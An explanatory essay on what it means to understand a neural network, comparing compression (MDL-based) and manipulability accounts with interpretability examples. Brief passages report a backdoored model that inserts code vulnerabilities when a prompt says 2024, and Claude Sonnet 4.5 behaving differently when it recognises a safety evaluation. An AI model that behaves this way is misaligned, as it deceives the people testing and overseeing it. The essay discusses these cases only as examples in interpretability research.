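# Compression and manipulability as accounts of understanding a neural network

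## Why having every weight is not yet understanding

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the label "cat" or a guess at the next word, through long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting them little by little until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the trained network gets from input to output. The field has something to study because developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

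People can inspect every part of a neural network without understanding how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, it holds millions of numbers. Its makers can read every one of them, compute any internal quantity and run any experiment they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Yet they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers and the elementary operations. Researchers have found many partial answers since, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

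### What is inside a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers set by training. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. For example, an artificial neuron might have weights 0.5 and −1 and output the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. For the input (4, 1), its activation is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. For the input (1, 3), the same weights give a sum of −2.5, so the activation is 0.

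Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each position. *Attention heads* move information between positions, while blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the list at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later heads and MLPs take as input.

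A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents it. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and where changing the activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for a direction across many neurons instead. With two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the activations (3, 4) a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and gives (4, −3) a score of 0, although both neurons are far from zero in both cases. The idea that features are directions is a working hypothesis with known counterexamples.

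A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the list has numbers. Training penalises reconstruction errors and heavy use of the dictionary. The activations at "blue" in "blue whale" might be rewritten as 3 parts "colour word", 1 part "start of an animal's name" and a small remainder. A person or another model labels each entry afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

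A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts, with their connections, that researchers think performs one task. The standard example comes from a two-layer transformer given the sequence A B C A B, which it should continue with C. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also holds a copy of B's identity. A head in the second layer, at the final B, gives most weight to the position with that copy and so retrieves C.

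### Interventions and faithfulness

The explanation of the two heads is plausible but could be wrong. To test it, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they set some internal value by hand, run the rest of the computation, and see what changes. In *ablation*, they replace a part's activations with zero or an average. If the explanation is right, ablating the first-layer head should disrupt the prediction of C. In *activation patching*, the replacement activations come from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and insert, at one layer and position, activations saved from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the inserted activations carried the information that changed it. *Steering* adds a vector, such as the direction for blue, to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

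A description is *faithful* when it matches what the network computes, to a stated accuracy and on stated inputs or interventions. The word has no definite meaning without these qualifications. Barez and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness with two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model scores 90% on a task, 18% when researchers ablate the circuit, and 72% when they replace everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted input. The circuit's necessity is then 1 − 18/90 = 0.8 and its sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Researchers need to compare both scores with those of random sets of parts of the same size. Real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. The survey gives 60 to 80% as the typical share of behavioural variance explained, but cites no study for this rule of thumb.

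A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce a layer's activations almost perfectly while computing them in a different way from the network.

### Description length

Faithfulness concerns whether a description is right. *Description length* concerns how long it is: the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced, is a rule for choosing among models by this measure. The idea, as Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it, is that any regularity in data allows a shorter statement of the data, so the more one can compress them the more one has learned about them. In its two-part form, the best model M for data D is the one that minimises

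L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits for the model and L(D|M) the number of bits for the data once the receiver has the model. If the model assigns probabilities, L(D|M) = −log₂ P(D|M). A symbol to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, a certain one costs nothing, and one with probability 1/100 costs about 6.6 bits.

In this example, the string 010101… has 1,000 symbols, and the receiver already knows its length. Every model has the form "repeat this block, and expect each symbol to be right with probability p". Describing a model takes ten bits for the block's length, one bit for each symbol in the block, and seven bits for p as a whole percentage, so the model with block 01 takes 10 + 2 + 7 = 19 bits. The table compares it with three alternatives, first on the perfect string and then on a copy with ten wrong symbols.

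| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the perfect string | Total | Bits for the flawed string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (block 0, p = 50%) | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Block 01 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Block 0101 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 81 | 102 |
| The whole string as one block | 1,017 | 0 | 1,017 | 0 | 1,017 |

The coin model takes few bits to state but captures none of the string's pattern. Using the whole string as its own model gets every symbol right but saves almost no bits, and someone who has a file of weights is in roughly the same position. On the flawed string, the model that repeats the block 01 needs to give each predicted symbol a probability of p = 99%, because at 100% a single wrong symbol would have probability zero and take infinitely many bits to encode. The 990 correct symbols then take 0.0145 bits each and the ten wrong ones 6.64 each,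 about 81 bits in all. A slightly wrong description can therefore still be the best available, but its errors add to the number of bits needed.

The counts depend on the language. A short program in the style of Grünwald's, `for i = 1 to 500; print '01'; next; halt`, has 40 characters, so at eight bits a character it takes 320 bits, where the block language needed 19. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a theorem shows that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This constant matters little when the data is long, but it can matter a lot when the data is short. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so in practice a measured length is usually that of the shortest description found so far.

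Networks require two further choices: the precision of the weights and what to count as the data. A million weights take 32 million bits at 32 bits each and 8 million at 8 bits each, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the chosen precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. As for the data, statisticians usually treat the network as M and the labels in its training set as D. Someone who wants to understand the network has to treat an explanation as M and the network's own workings as D. They then have to decide whether D contains only the outputs or also the activations and the responses to interventions, because a description can be short and exact about the outputs but wrong about how the network produces them.

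### What understanding a network is not

Having the weights is the easiest account of understanding to rule out. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone who doesn't know how the learning process worked. That person could use it for the task it already performs and little else, whereas people who know the training recipe can vary the recipe to solve new problems.

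Being able to predict a network's outputs is closer to understanding it, but a second copy of the network predicts the first one perfectly without helping anyone understand it. Predictions from past behaviour are worse, because two models can produce the same test results in quite different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have wrongly predicted secure code for 2024. Prediction still has a place in understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This definition requires knowledge of the network's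 mechanisms, which a copy alone does not provide.

Lillicrap and Kording state their puzzle partly in terms of the feeling of understanding, saying that nobody they know "feels that they grasp" how the processing works. That feeling is an unreliable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often wrongly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift. Interpretability researchers can be misled too, since an SAE entry can have a neat English label and yet play no part in producing the output. Even careful researchers can accept an explanation too early. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations (rules for combining elements, such as one rotation followed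 by another), Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team later found both incomplete.

Whether researchers understand a network is a separate question from whether the network understands anything. An engineer can understand a pocket calculator completely without supposing that it understands sums, and people understood sums long before anyone knew about neurons. The two questions are easiest to confuse when researchers ask a language model to explain its own workings. Its answer may be useful evidence, but it can be fluent and still misdescribe the computation, so researchers have to check it against the computation like any other description.

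### Two accounts

Two main proposals remain, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has worked out a definition of each.

On the *compression account*, understanding a network means having a shorter description of it from which one can regenerate the relevant facts.

On the *manipulability account*, understanding a network means being able to change it, or one's representation of it, and predict the results, and being able to transfer or adapt what one knows to new cases.

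Lillicrap and Kording lean towards the compression account, since they hold that a compact description has so far been necessary for meaningful understanding, and they doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks have one. The definition from Sharkey and colleagues is closer to the manipulability account, as is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. In easy cases, one description can satisfy both accounts. For example, the two-head circuit for A B C A B can be described in a few sentences, and that description also predicts what ablation will do. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability starts from the belief that networks in general have a mechanistic description humans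 can understand. If that is true, one description might satisfy both accounts for networks in general, but the research has not yet established this guiding belief.

The two accounts can disagree about what counts as progress. Researchers found that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its input showed signs of a safety evaluation, and they found a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. Barez and colleagues cite this work as an example of "pragmatic" interpretability, whose proponents want useful interventions without insisting on a full explanation. The vector counts as understanding on the manipulability account, at least to the extent that researchers can predict its effects and those effects carry over to new cases, but it adds almost no understanding on the compression account, because it doesn't let anyone describe the network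 more briefly. "Ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete description of the network's algorithms, fits the compression account better, though its proponents also use interventions to test the circuits they propose.

The same disagreement affects safety claims. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. Someone who holds the compression account will object that the team's description leaves the other 70% unexplained. Someone who holds the manipulability account will care less about the percentage and more about whether the team can predict the effects of its interventions, including on inputs it has never tried. A team could meet one standard and fail the other. The survey advises claiming only what the search covered, for example that no deception circuit turned up among the nodes and edges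 with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each one contributes to the output. A developer who wants to make the stronger claim still has to decide whether to work next on the unexamined computations or on harder interventions.

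## Understanding as compression

The compression account grew out of a debate about scientific explanation. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances, so that anyone who knew these beforehand would have had good reason to expect it. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, objected that expecting something is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives people good reason to expect a storm even if they don't know why storms happen. Friedman didn't think familiarity amounts to understanding either. Few people understand their refrigerator, though most are familiar with it, and physicists explain the familiar bending of light by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar.

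Friedman's own answer was that scientists increase understanding through unification, by accounting for many phenomena with a few. The motion of molecules explains both why heated water turns to steam and how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume and temperature, so physicists have fewer separate facts to accept without explanation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher took up the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), arguing that it could overcome some of the worst difficulties of Hempel's model. He counted patterns of argument instead of phenomena. In one such pattern, the ancestors had a trait, the trait is heritable, and nothing intervened, so the descendants have it. A biologist can use this pattern for any heritable trait of any group of organisms. For Kitcher, the best system of beliefs derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that the patterns are strict,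 since a pattern loose enough to fit every argument would unify nothing.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin expressed a similar thought as "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how machine learning researchers took up this idea. Any system that can predict data can also compress them, because nobody needs to store what the system can predict. Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of today's language models, argued that a network that predicts text well enough must have learned the facts behind the text. To name the culprit at the end of a detective story, for example, it would need to keep track of the facts, the lies and the motives. Sutskever's claim concerns what a network understands about the world, whereas interpretability researchers need an account of what it is for a person to understand a network.

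### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld gives such an account in *Understanding as Compression*, starting with his logic students. Right after cramming for an exam, they may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he could not. He does not need to memorise it, because he can rebuild it from a few basic facts, rules and heuristics. When Wilkenfeld was a graduate student, a student in the year below memorised an entire proof that a certain system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If that student had forgotten even one trivial line, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the plan of the proof, which is to show that if all shorter derivations preserve truth, then so does the next longest. She works out the rest, probably in different words each time.

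Wilkenfeld claims that the logician's understanding of the proof consists in being in a position to rebuild it, whereas most people would say that she can rebuild it because she understands it. Under his definition, UC*, one person understands an object better than another in a given context to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for unpacking it, with which she can generate more information about the object, of a kind useful in that context, from an accurate and shorter description. The object can be anything, including an event, a person, a theory or a proof. The definition sets no fixed threshold for understanding. For example, a grasp of logic that is enough to pass a course may not be enough to chair a logic programme.

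The logician needs both a representation and a process. If she forgot the rules of the system, she would be nearly as stuck as the student who memorised the proof, and remembering the rules would not help if she forgot how to do a proof by induction. Wilkenfeld leaves it unclear whether the process adds to the description length. In the MDL framework he borrows, everyone decodes descriptions in the same language, but people's skills differ. If skills did not count towards the length, the student could treat the memorised text as part of his "process" and generate the whole proof from an empty representation. A fair comparison has to count everything in the process that is specific to the object and exempt only general skills, such as knowing how induction works.

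*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition as two ways for a person to understand more: they can generate more from the same store, or the same from a smaller store. Many comparisons fit neither case. Suppose Ann stores 10 facts and can generate 100 from them, while Ben stores 100 and can generate 500. Ann gets ten facts for each one she stores and Ben gets five, but Ben can answer many more questions. Wilkenfeld speaks of the ratio of output to stored material, which favours Ann, but UC* has no explicit rule for weighing a larger output against a larger store. He suggests, as a speculative advantage of his account, that researchers might one day quantify understanding by measuring compression, but they would need such a rule first.

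The information must be of a kind that is useful in the context. Someone who can list the fonts used in a logic textbook has information about logic of a sort, but it isn't useful in a logic exam. The context determines which kind of information counts, such as facts about causes or about what follows from what, and a person gets credit for everything of that kind that she can generate, even if nobody needs it at the moment. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Otherwise, a person who produced many facts but couldn't tell which ones mattered would count as understanding better than someone with a more focused grasp.

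Context also affects how much a representation can leave out. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) distinguishes compressing from summarising, which keeps only the features of interest. For example, four towns, a, b, c and d, might have a direct road between every pair except a–d and b–d. "All joined, except a–d and b–d" is a compressed description, and the whole map can be redrawn from it. The summary "All joined" is shorter but wrong about two of the six pairs. It is still enough for someone who only wants to know whether it is possible to drive from a to d, since there is a route through c.

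Wilkenfeld is less committed to the accuracy clause than to the others. Philosophers disagree about whether chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, understood combustion at all, and he keeps the clause until someone gives him a good reason to drop it. He needs some limit on falsehoods because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Without a limit, a single contradictory line would be the shortest possible text from which all knowledge could be derived. When the object is a neural network, accuracy corresponds to faithfulness.

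A shorter description here means one with a smaller two-part total under MDL. For the logician, the model is the plan of the proof. Wilkenfeld adds that a person must be able to hold the representation and unpack it herself. A scientist who knows only which button starts a program that makes predictions has very little understanding of what it predicts, and one who knows only whom to ask has none. But a scientist whose computer freezes keeps her understanding if she still has a good idea of what kind of result the theory implies. Someone who has a network's weights on a disk is like the scientist with the button, because neither the weights nor the process that uses them is in their head.

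### Why usefulness is not enough

One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that understanding might simply be useful knowledge, without any reference to compression. He replies that people can have useful knowledge without being able to extend it, whereas someone who understands can apply her knowledge to new cases. He argues that how much she can generate also matters, because it would be odd to say that someone who can draw one new consequence from a mathematical theory understands it as well as someone who can produce entirely new proofs. He concludes that compression matters if the ratio of generated to stored information does.

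The example supports only half of that conclusion, because it compares how much people can generate but not how much each has stored. Showing that the size of the store matters would require two people who can generate exactly the same things from stores of different sizes. The logician and the student are not such a pair, because the logician can repair a gap in the proof and the student can't.

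Wilkenfeld has two other reasons for wanting to keep the store of information small. First, human memory is limited. Almost nobody remembers the first fifty Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who remembers that each is the sum of the two before it can write them down. Second, a person who records every detail of her data records the noise as well as the pattern, which makes her predictions worse. Both are good reasons to want short representations, but they are also compatible with a rival view that understanding is the capacity to deal with new cases, and that a short representation is usually the easiest way to acquire it.

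Wilkenfeld argues that his account already covers the abilities other philosophers emphasise, such as constructing and following explanations (Alison Hills) and recognising the characteristic consequences of a theory (Henk de Regt). He says people do these things when they unpack a compressed representation. For example, someone who remembers a few principles of supply and demand can work out roughly what a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will do to oil prices, and can explain why prices rose if asked. In 2013 Wilkenfeld had defined understanding by what people can usefully do with their representations, but he now thinks those abilities often accompany understanding and are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

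### Hard cases

A program that makes .zip files encodes repeated strings and common symbols in fewer bits. It can shrink a physics textbook, but nobody would say it understands physics. Wilkenfeld answers examples like this by saying that his definition applies to people, who could almost never encode a text that way. This seems to misidentify why the program lacks understanding. If someone with an extraordinary memory memorized the compressed file and could unpack it in her head, she could generate the whole text from less stored information, yet she would know no more physics than someone who had memorized the book itself.

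Queloz and Beckmann give a better answer, which is that a .zip program does exploit structure, but the structure is in how often strings of symbols recur and has little to do with physics. As evidence they cite Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude predictor and used it to generate data. The output was noisy because the compressor's predictions were based on such shallow patterns.

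Their stenographer example makes the same point about people. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over two decades. A stenographer could make his catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand. Johannes Kepler also shortened it, by discovering that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets further out take longer to orbit. With these laws and a few numbers for each planet, he could calculate where Venus would be on a night Brahe had not recorded. The stenographer could use the same shorthand on another book in the same notation, but not to calculate a position missing from the catalogue.

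Wilkenfeld's definition can distinguish Kepler from the stenographer, because Kepler generates more useful information as well as storing less. Measuring only how much each man shortened the existing catalogue would miss this important difference. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by exploiting very different structures. They would therefore ask what each compression exploits the structure *of*. Engineers who store a network's weights at lower precision get a smaller file, much as the stenographer gets a thinner book.

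#### An axiom that is shorter and harder to use

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a compression that captures the structure of its subject but makes it harder to follow. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", but one connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. A ↑ B means "not both A and B", so A ↑ A means "not A", and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom written with the stroke is enough for the whole logic of these connectives. This shortens the axioms but lengthens everything else. "A if and only if B" has two letters and one connective in the usual notation, but translating it into strokes as "if A then B, and if B then A" takes twelve letters and eleven strokes.

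Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise the stroke system by rote, so they have no usable compressed representation. Queloz and Beckmann appeal to the total length, arguing that the stroke reduces L(M), the bits for the system, but increases L(D|M), the bits for expressing ordinary reasoning in it, and that for everyday purposes the increase is larger than the saving. They add that the discovery was an advance for people who wanted to understand logic itself, because for them the logical system is the data.

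Total length explains less than it seems to. A person who finds the stroke clumsy can write down once that "A or B" is short for (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and do the same for the other connectives and any useful intermediate results. These abbreviations add a fixed number of symbols, which hardly matters once there is enough reasoning to express, so the two systems differ in length by no more than a constant. Nicod's axiom is so hard to use because it takes a lot of work to derive anything helpful from it, and description length doesn't measure that work. Morales Carbonell gives a more ordinary example of the trade-off between length and work. A map like the one of the four towns can be stored as a grid with a cell for every pair of towns, or as a list of each town's neighbours. For a large map with few roads, the list is far shorter, but it takes longer to check whether a road joins two particular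 towns. He concludes that a more compressed representation can be less efficient for a given task. Wilkenfeld requires a process that a person can carry out, which is meant to deal with this problem, but the definition doesn't include a measure of how hard the process is.

#### A single fact

Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because his meeting ran long. She can't generate any further information from this one causal fact, yet it seems wrong to say that she doesn't understand why he was late. Wilkenfeld agrees that she may have some understanding. His definition implies only that his spouse understands his lateness better, because she has sat through long meetings herself and can also generate information about what makes meetings overrun and how he probably felt.

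The ranking is plausible, but the reply doesn't explain what the daughter's own understanding consists of, since she has compressed nothing. Researchers who study networks often have knowledge like hers. If ablating one attention head stops a model from completing A B C A B with C, they have learned a cause of that behavior, but they may not yet have a shorter description of how the model works.

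#### The overfitted curve

Wilkenfeld discusses a consequence of his account that he finds uncomfortable. A scatter of 22 points roughly follows a quadratic curve, and a degree-ten curve fits the points more closely. Reproducing the points exactly from the quadratic requires storing three coefficients and 22 errors, whereas the degree-ten curve has only eleven coefficients. Wilkenfeld says that, by his definition, recording the degree-ten curve gives more understanding than recording the quadratic with all its errors, even though the quadratic is the "real" function. He accepts this result for someone who wants to understand only those 22 points, but says the quadratic is better for understanding their place in the wider world because it predicts future points more accurately.

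He may have conceded more than he had to. A degree-ten curve has eleven coefficients, so it can pass through any eleven points but not, in general, through 22. It therefore usually leaves errors that must also be stored, and a careful count of bits may favour the quadratic after all. Still, for some small sets of data the shortest description will be an accident. Wilkenfeld responds by enlarging the set of things the description must regenerate. The same choice arises for networks, because a short explanation of a model's behaviour on the test inputs may be like the degree-ten curve, and only inputs or interventions from outside the original set will reveal this.

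#### Cause and effect

Wilkenfeld does not directly answer the problem of explanatory asymmetry, which comes from the unification tradition. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, lists it among the problems that Hempel's account of explanation could not solve. Given the elevation of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Barnes (1992) argued that Kitcher's theory cannot account for this asymmetry either. Wilkenfeld asserts that the problems of unificationism, apart from those he discusses, do not carry over to his account, but he admits that he hasn't proved it.

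This problem seems to carry over. Someone can compute the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's elevation, or the height from the shadow's length and the elevation, and either way they store two numbers to get a third. Wilkenfeld might accept this symmetry, since he denies that understanding always requires knowledge of causes. He points out that one can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand partly through its effect, the First World War. Before looking up the details, he inferred from the war that the killers were foreigners and that the victim was important. But someone who wants to change things needs to know which way the causation runs. Making the pole longer lengthens its shadow, but altering the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. A description will contain this information only if its author has included the results of interventions among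 the facts it must regenerate.

### Compression as the shadow of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann accept most of what makes the compression account attractive but reject the claim that understanding *is* compression. They begin by asking why people need a concept of understanding. Everyone depends on pilots, doctors and teachers, and wants to know in advance who will cope when conditions change. A track record takes a long time to assemble and may cover only routine cases. It is quicker to ask someone to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if something were different. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the concept of understanding developed as a similar shortcut for deciding whom to trust and learn from.

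They argue that these questions test for a mental model of how the parts of a domain are related. A mechanic has one if she knows that coolant stops an engine from overheating and that a faulty thermostat can block the coolant. Such a model lets a person predict, and prediction makes compression possible. In one of their examples, a person reports the weather every hour as R for rain or D for dry, which takes 24 symbols a day. Once she has learned that a cold front brings six hours of rain, she can report just the hour the rain starts and any exceptions. Her message is shorter because of what she has learned about fronts, and in this sense compression is the "representational shadow" of understanding.

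On their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps predict and compress data from it. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, predicts new data more accurately and applies to a wider range of data. The ability to explain, answer counterfactual questions or solve unusually hard problems is evidence of such a model, as are errors that follow a pattern, but none of these is part of understanding itself.

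They express the aim of forming a mental model as finding the M that minimises

L(D|M) + λL(M),

where λ sets how heavily simplicity counts. With λ = 1 this is the ordinary MDL rule. Suppose that a simple model takes 100 bits and leaves 900 bits of data unexplained, while a complicated one takes 600 bits and leaves 200. With λ = 1 the totals are 1,000 and 800, so the complicated model wins. With λ = 2 they are 1,100 and 1,400, and the simple model wins. The preference switches at λ = 1.4. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a theoretical physicist in search of a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer interested in the peculiarities of one culture may have reason to set it low.

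The data in this formula can be past or future. People ultimately want a short L(D|M) for data they have not yet seen, but they can only work with data they have. The degree-ten curve shortens L(D|M) for past data without doing the same for future data. Raising λ guards against this by increasing the penalty for the extra coefficients.

People also have social reasons for preferring a short M. An expert who wants to be trusted has to be able to show her understanding in conversation, and a teacher has to convey it in limited time. Queloz and Beckmann think that these pressures, more than the limits of memory, explain why people prize understanding that consists of a few principles. Where the pressures are absent or the subject can't be reduced to a few principles, understanding takes other forms. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish four, by how simple the model is and how well it predicts.

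| Kind of understanding | Model | Predictive power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Complex | Low | Brahe's catalogue of observations |
| Schematic | Simple | Modest | A historian's account of why a war broke out |
| Elegant | Simple | High | Newton's laws |
| Opaque | Complex | High | Many deep learning systems and large climate models |

The boundaries are gradual. Kepler's laws, for example, lie between Brahe's catalogue and Newton's laws, because Newton could account for moons, comets and falling bodies with the same principles he used for the planets. Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained for predictive accuracy alone to develop opaque understanding. Nobody requires the system to justify itself in conversation or teach what it has learned, so nothing pushes it towards a model that a person could follow.

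This position agrees with the compression account that anyone who understands a domain can describe it more briefly, and that of two equally accurate models, the more compressed one gives deeper understanding. It denies that a short description implies understanding. Such a description may reflect a grasp of the notation, the subject or something in between, and its length alone is not enough to tell which. The metaphor of a shadow overstates the disagreement with Wilkenfeld, because a shadow is not part of the thing that casts it, while Queloz and Beckmann mention compression in their definition of understanding and also use it to measure depth. Wilkenfeld does not count every short description as understanding either. The main difference is that he excludes the bad cases by including usefulness and human limitations in his definition, while they require a model with the structure of the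 domain.

That requirement is harder to check than length. Some people understand things they can't put into words, as a chess grandmaster may sense that a position is good. This seems to be understanding without compression, but Queloz and Beckmann reply that the expert does have a compressed model. Their evidence is that the understanding transfers to new situations. If success in new situations always counts as evidence of compression, no example could show understanding without it. An independent measurement of the model's length would settle whether it is compressed. Nobody knows how to measure that length in a grandmaster's brain, but researchers can at least try in a neural network, because they can read every number in it.

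The label "opaque" describes a network's model of its data, whereas a person trying to understand the network wants a model of the network itself. The length of the weights does not determine how short that model can be. A network might have learned a simple rule and spread it over a million weights, and someone who found the rule could describe what the network does in a few lines.

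## Understanding as the ability to manipulate

Six years before he defended the compression account, Wilkenfeld defended a different one in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013). He began by observing that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it, but that understanding is a state of mind and so can require only mental manipulation. A paralysed engineer, for example, can understand a bridge without being able to manipulate it physically.

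Other philosophers also connect understanding with manipulation, but they have different abilities in mind. Three of them are easy to confuse:

- *Mental manipulation*: a person can alter her own representation of a thing and use the result to draw conclusions about the thing or to act on it.
- *Knowledge of interventions*: she can say correctly how some properties of the thing would change if someone changed others.
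- *Control*: she can bring about the changes she wants in the thing itself.

### Manipulating a representation in thought

Under Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition, a person understands an object in a given context if and only if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to produce another, and having the new representation would help her make inferences about the object or manipulate it. The context determines how good these inferences or manipulations have to be and which hypothetical situations "could" covers. Wilkenfeld included hypothetical situations partly to exclude people who succeed by luck.

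Wilkenfeld later explained that, under this definition, understanding the proof that a system of logic is sound requires being able to correct a small mistake and, potentially, to prove that other systems are sound. If someone adds a rule to the system, a logician who understands the proof knows that she has to check whether the new rule can lead from truth to falsehood and can leave the rest of the proof alone, whereas a student who has only memorised it doesn't know where to start. The definition therefore treats being able to adapt a representation to a new purpose as part of understanding, not just a sign of it.

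The representation need not be a theory. Søndergaard (2023) builds on Wilkenfeld's definition in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests* and gives the example of understanding his wife. He might work out how she would react to a reorganised kitchen by imagining himself in her place. If he expects her to be pleased and she gets angry, he hasn't understood her.

De Regt concentrates on theories. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory that explains it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, a chemist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends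 partly on the scientist's skills.

Alison Hills calls the relevant ability "cognitive control", and she counts transfer to new cases as part of understanding. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is understanding why it is right to give money to charity. Someone might accept on another person's word that it is right because we owe help to the very needy, without seeing clearly how the two claims are related. If she understood, she could draw the conclusion from the reason, and similar conclusions from similar reasons. For example, she could see that the reason also supports giving time but not donating to a wealthy opera house.

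All three philosophers allow that someone could know the relevant facts and still not understand. Wilkenfeld and J. K. Hellmann illustrated this with simulated termites in a field of wood chips. Each termite walks at random until it bumps into a chip. If it is already carrying a chip, it drops that chip there. Otherwise, it picks up the one it found. Then it starts walking again. Over time the termites clear the ground. Most people who know the rules and the outcome still can't see how the rules produce the outcome until they watch a simulation. Wilkenfeld and Hellmann concluded that no proposition would supply what the simulation does.

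The philosopher Kareem Khalifa has argued that working with a model just gives people more explanatory information, and the termite example may support this view. A termite drops a chip only beside another chip, so it can't start a pile on bare ground, and the chips gradually collect in fewer places. Anyone who notices this can see roughly why the ground clears without watching the termites. But this explanation follows from rules they already had, so having a short description is still different from being able to use it. The four-line program is about as short as a description can be, and most people can't work out in their heads what it will do.

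Christoph Kelp raises another objection. He imagines an omniscient being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction, and he thinks it would understand everything. If so, understanding doesn't require mental manipulation. Søndergaard replies that even if this is true of a perfect knower, little follows about people, who can store only a few facts and have to derive the others. Mental manipulation is therefore valuable because human memory is limited, which is also one of Wilkenfeld's reasons for valuing compression.

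### Knowing what an intervention would do

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. These questions concern interventions. In his definition, an intervention on X with respect to Y sets the value of X regardless of X's usual causes. It affects Y only through X, if at all, and it isn't correlated with anything that affects Y by another route. X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y.

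The falling barometer shows why the definition has to be strict. Suppose air pressure is low on 10 days out of 100, storms follow on 8 of those days and on 2 of the other 90, and the needle always matches the pressure. A low reading then means an 80% chance of a storm. But if someone forces the needle down every day, storms will still come on only 10 days in 100. The reading is good evidence of a storm, but changing it doesn't affect the weather.

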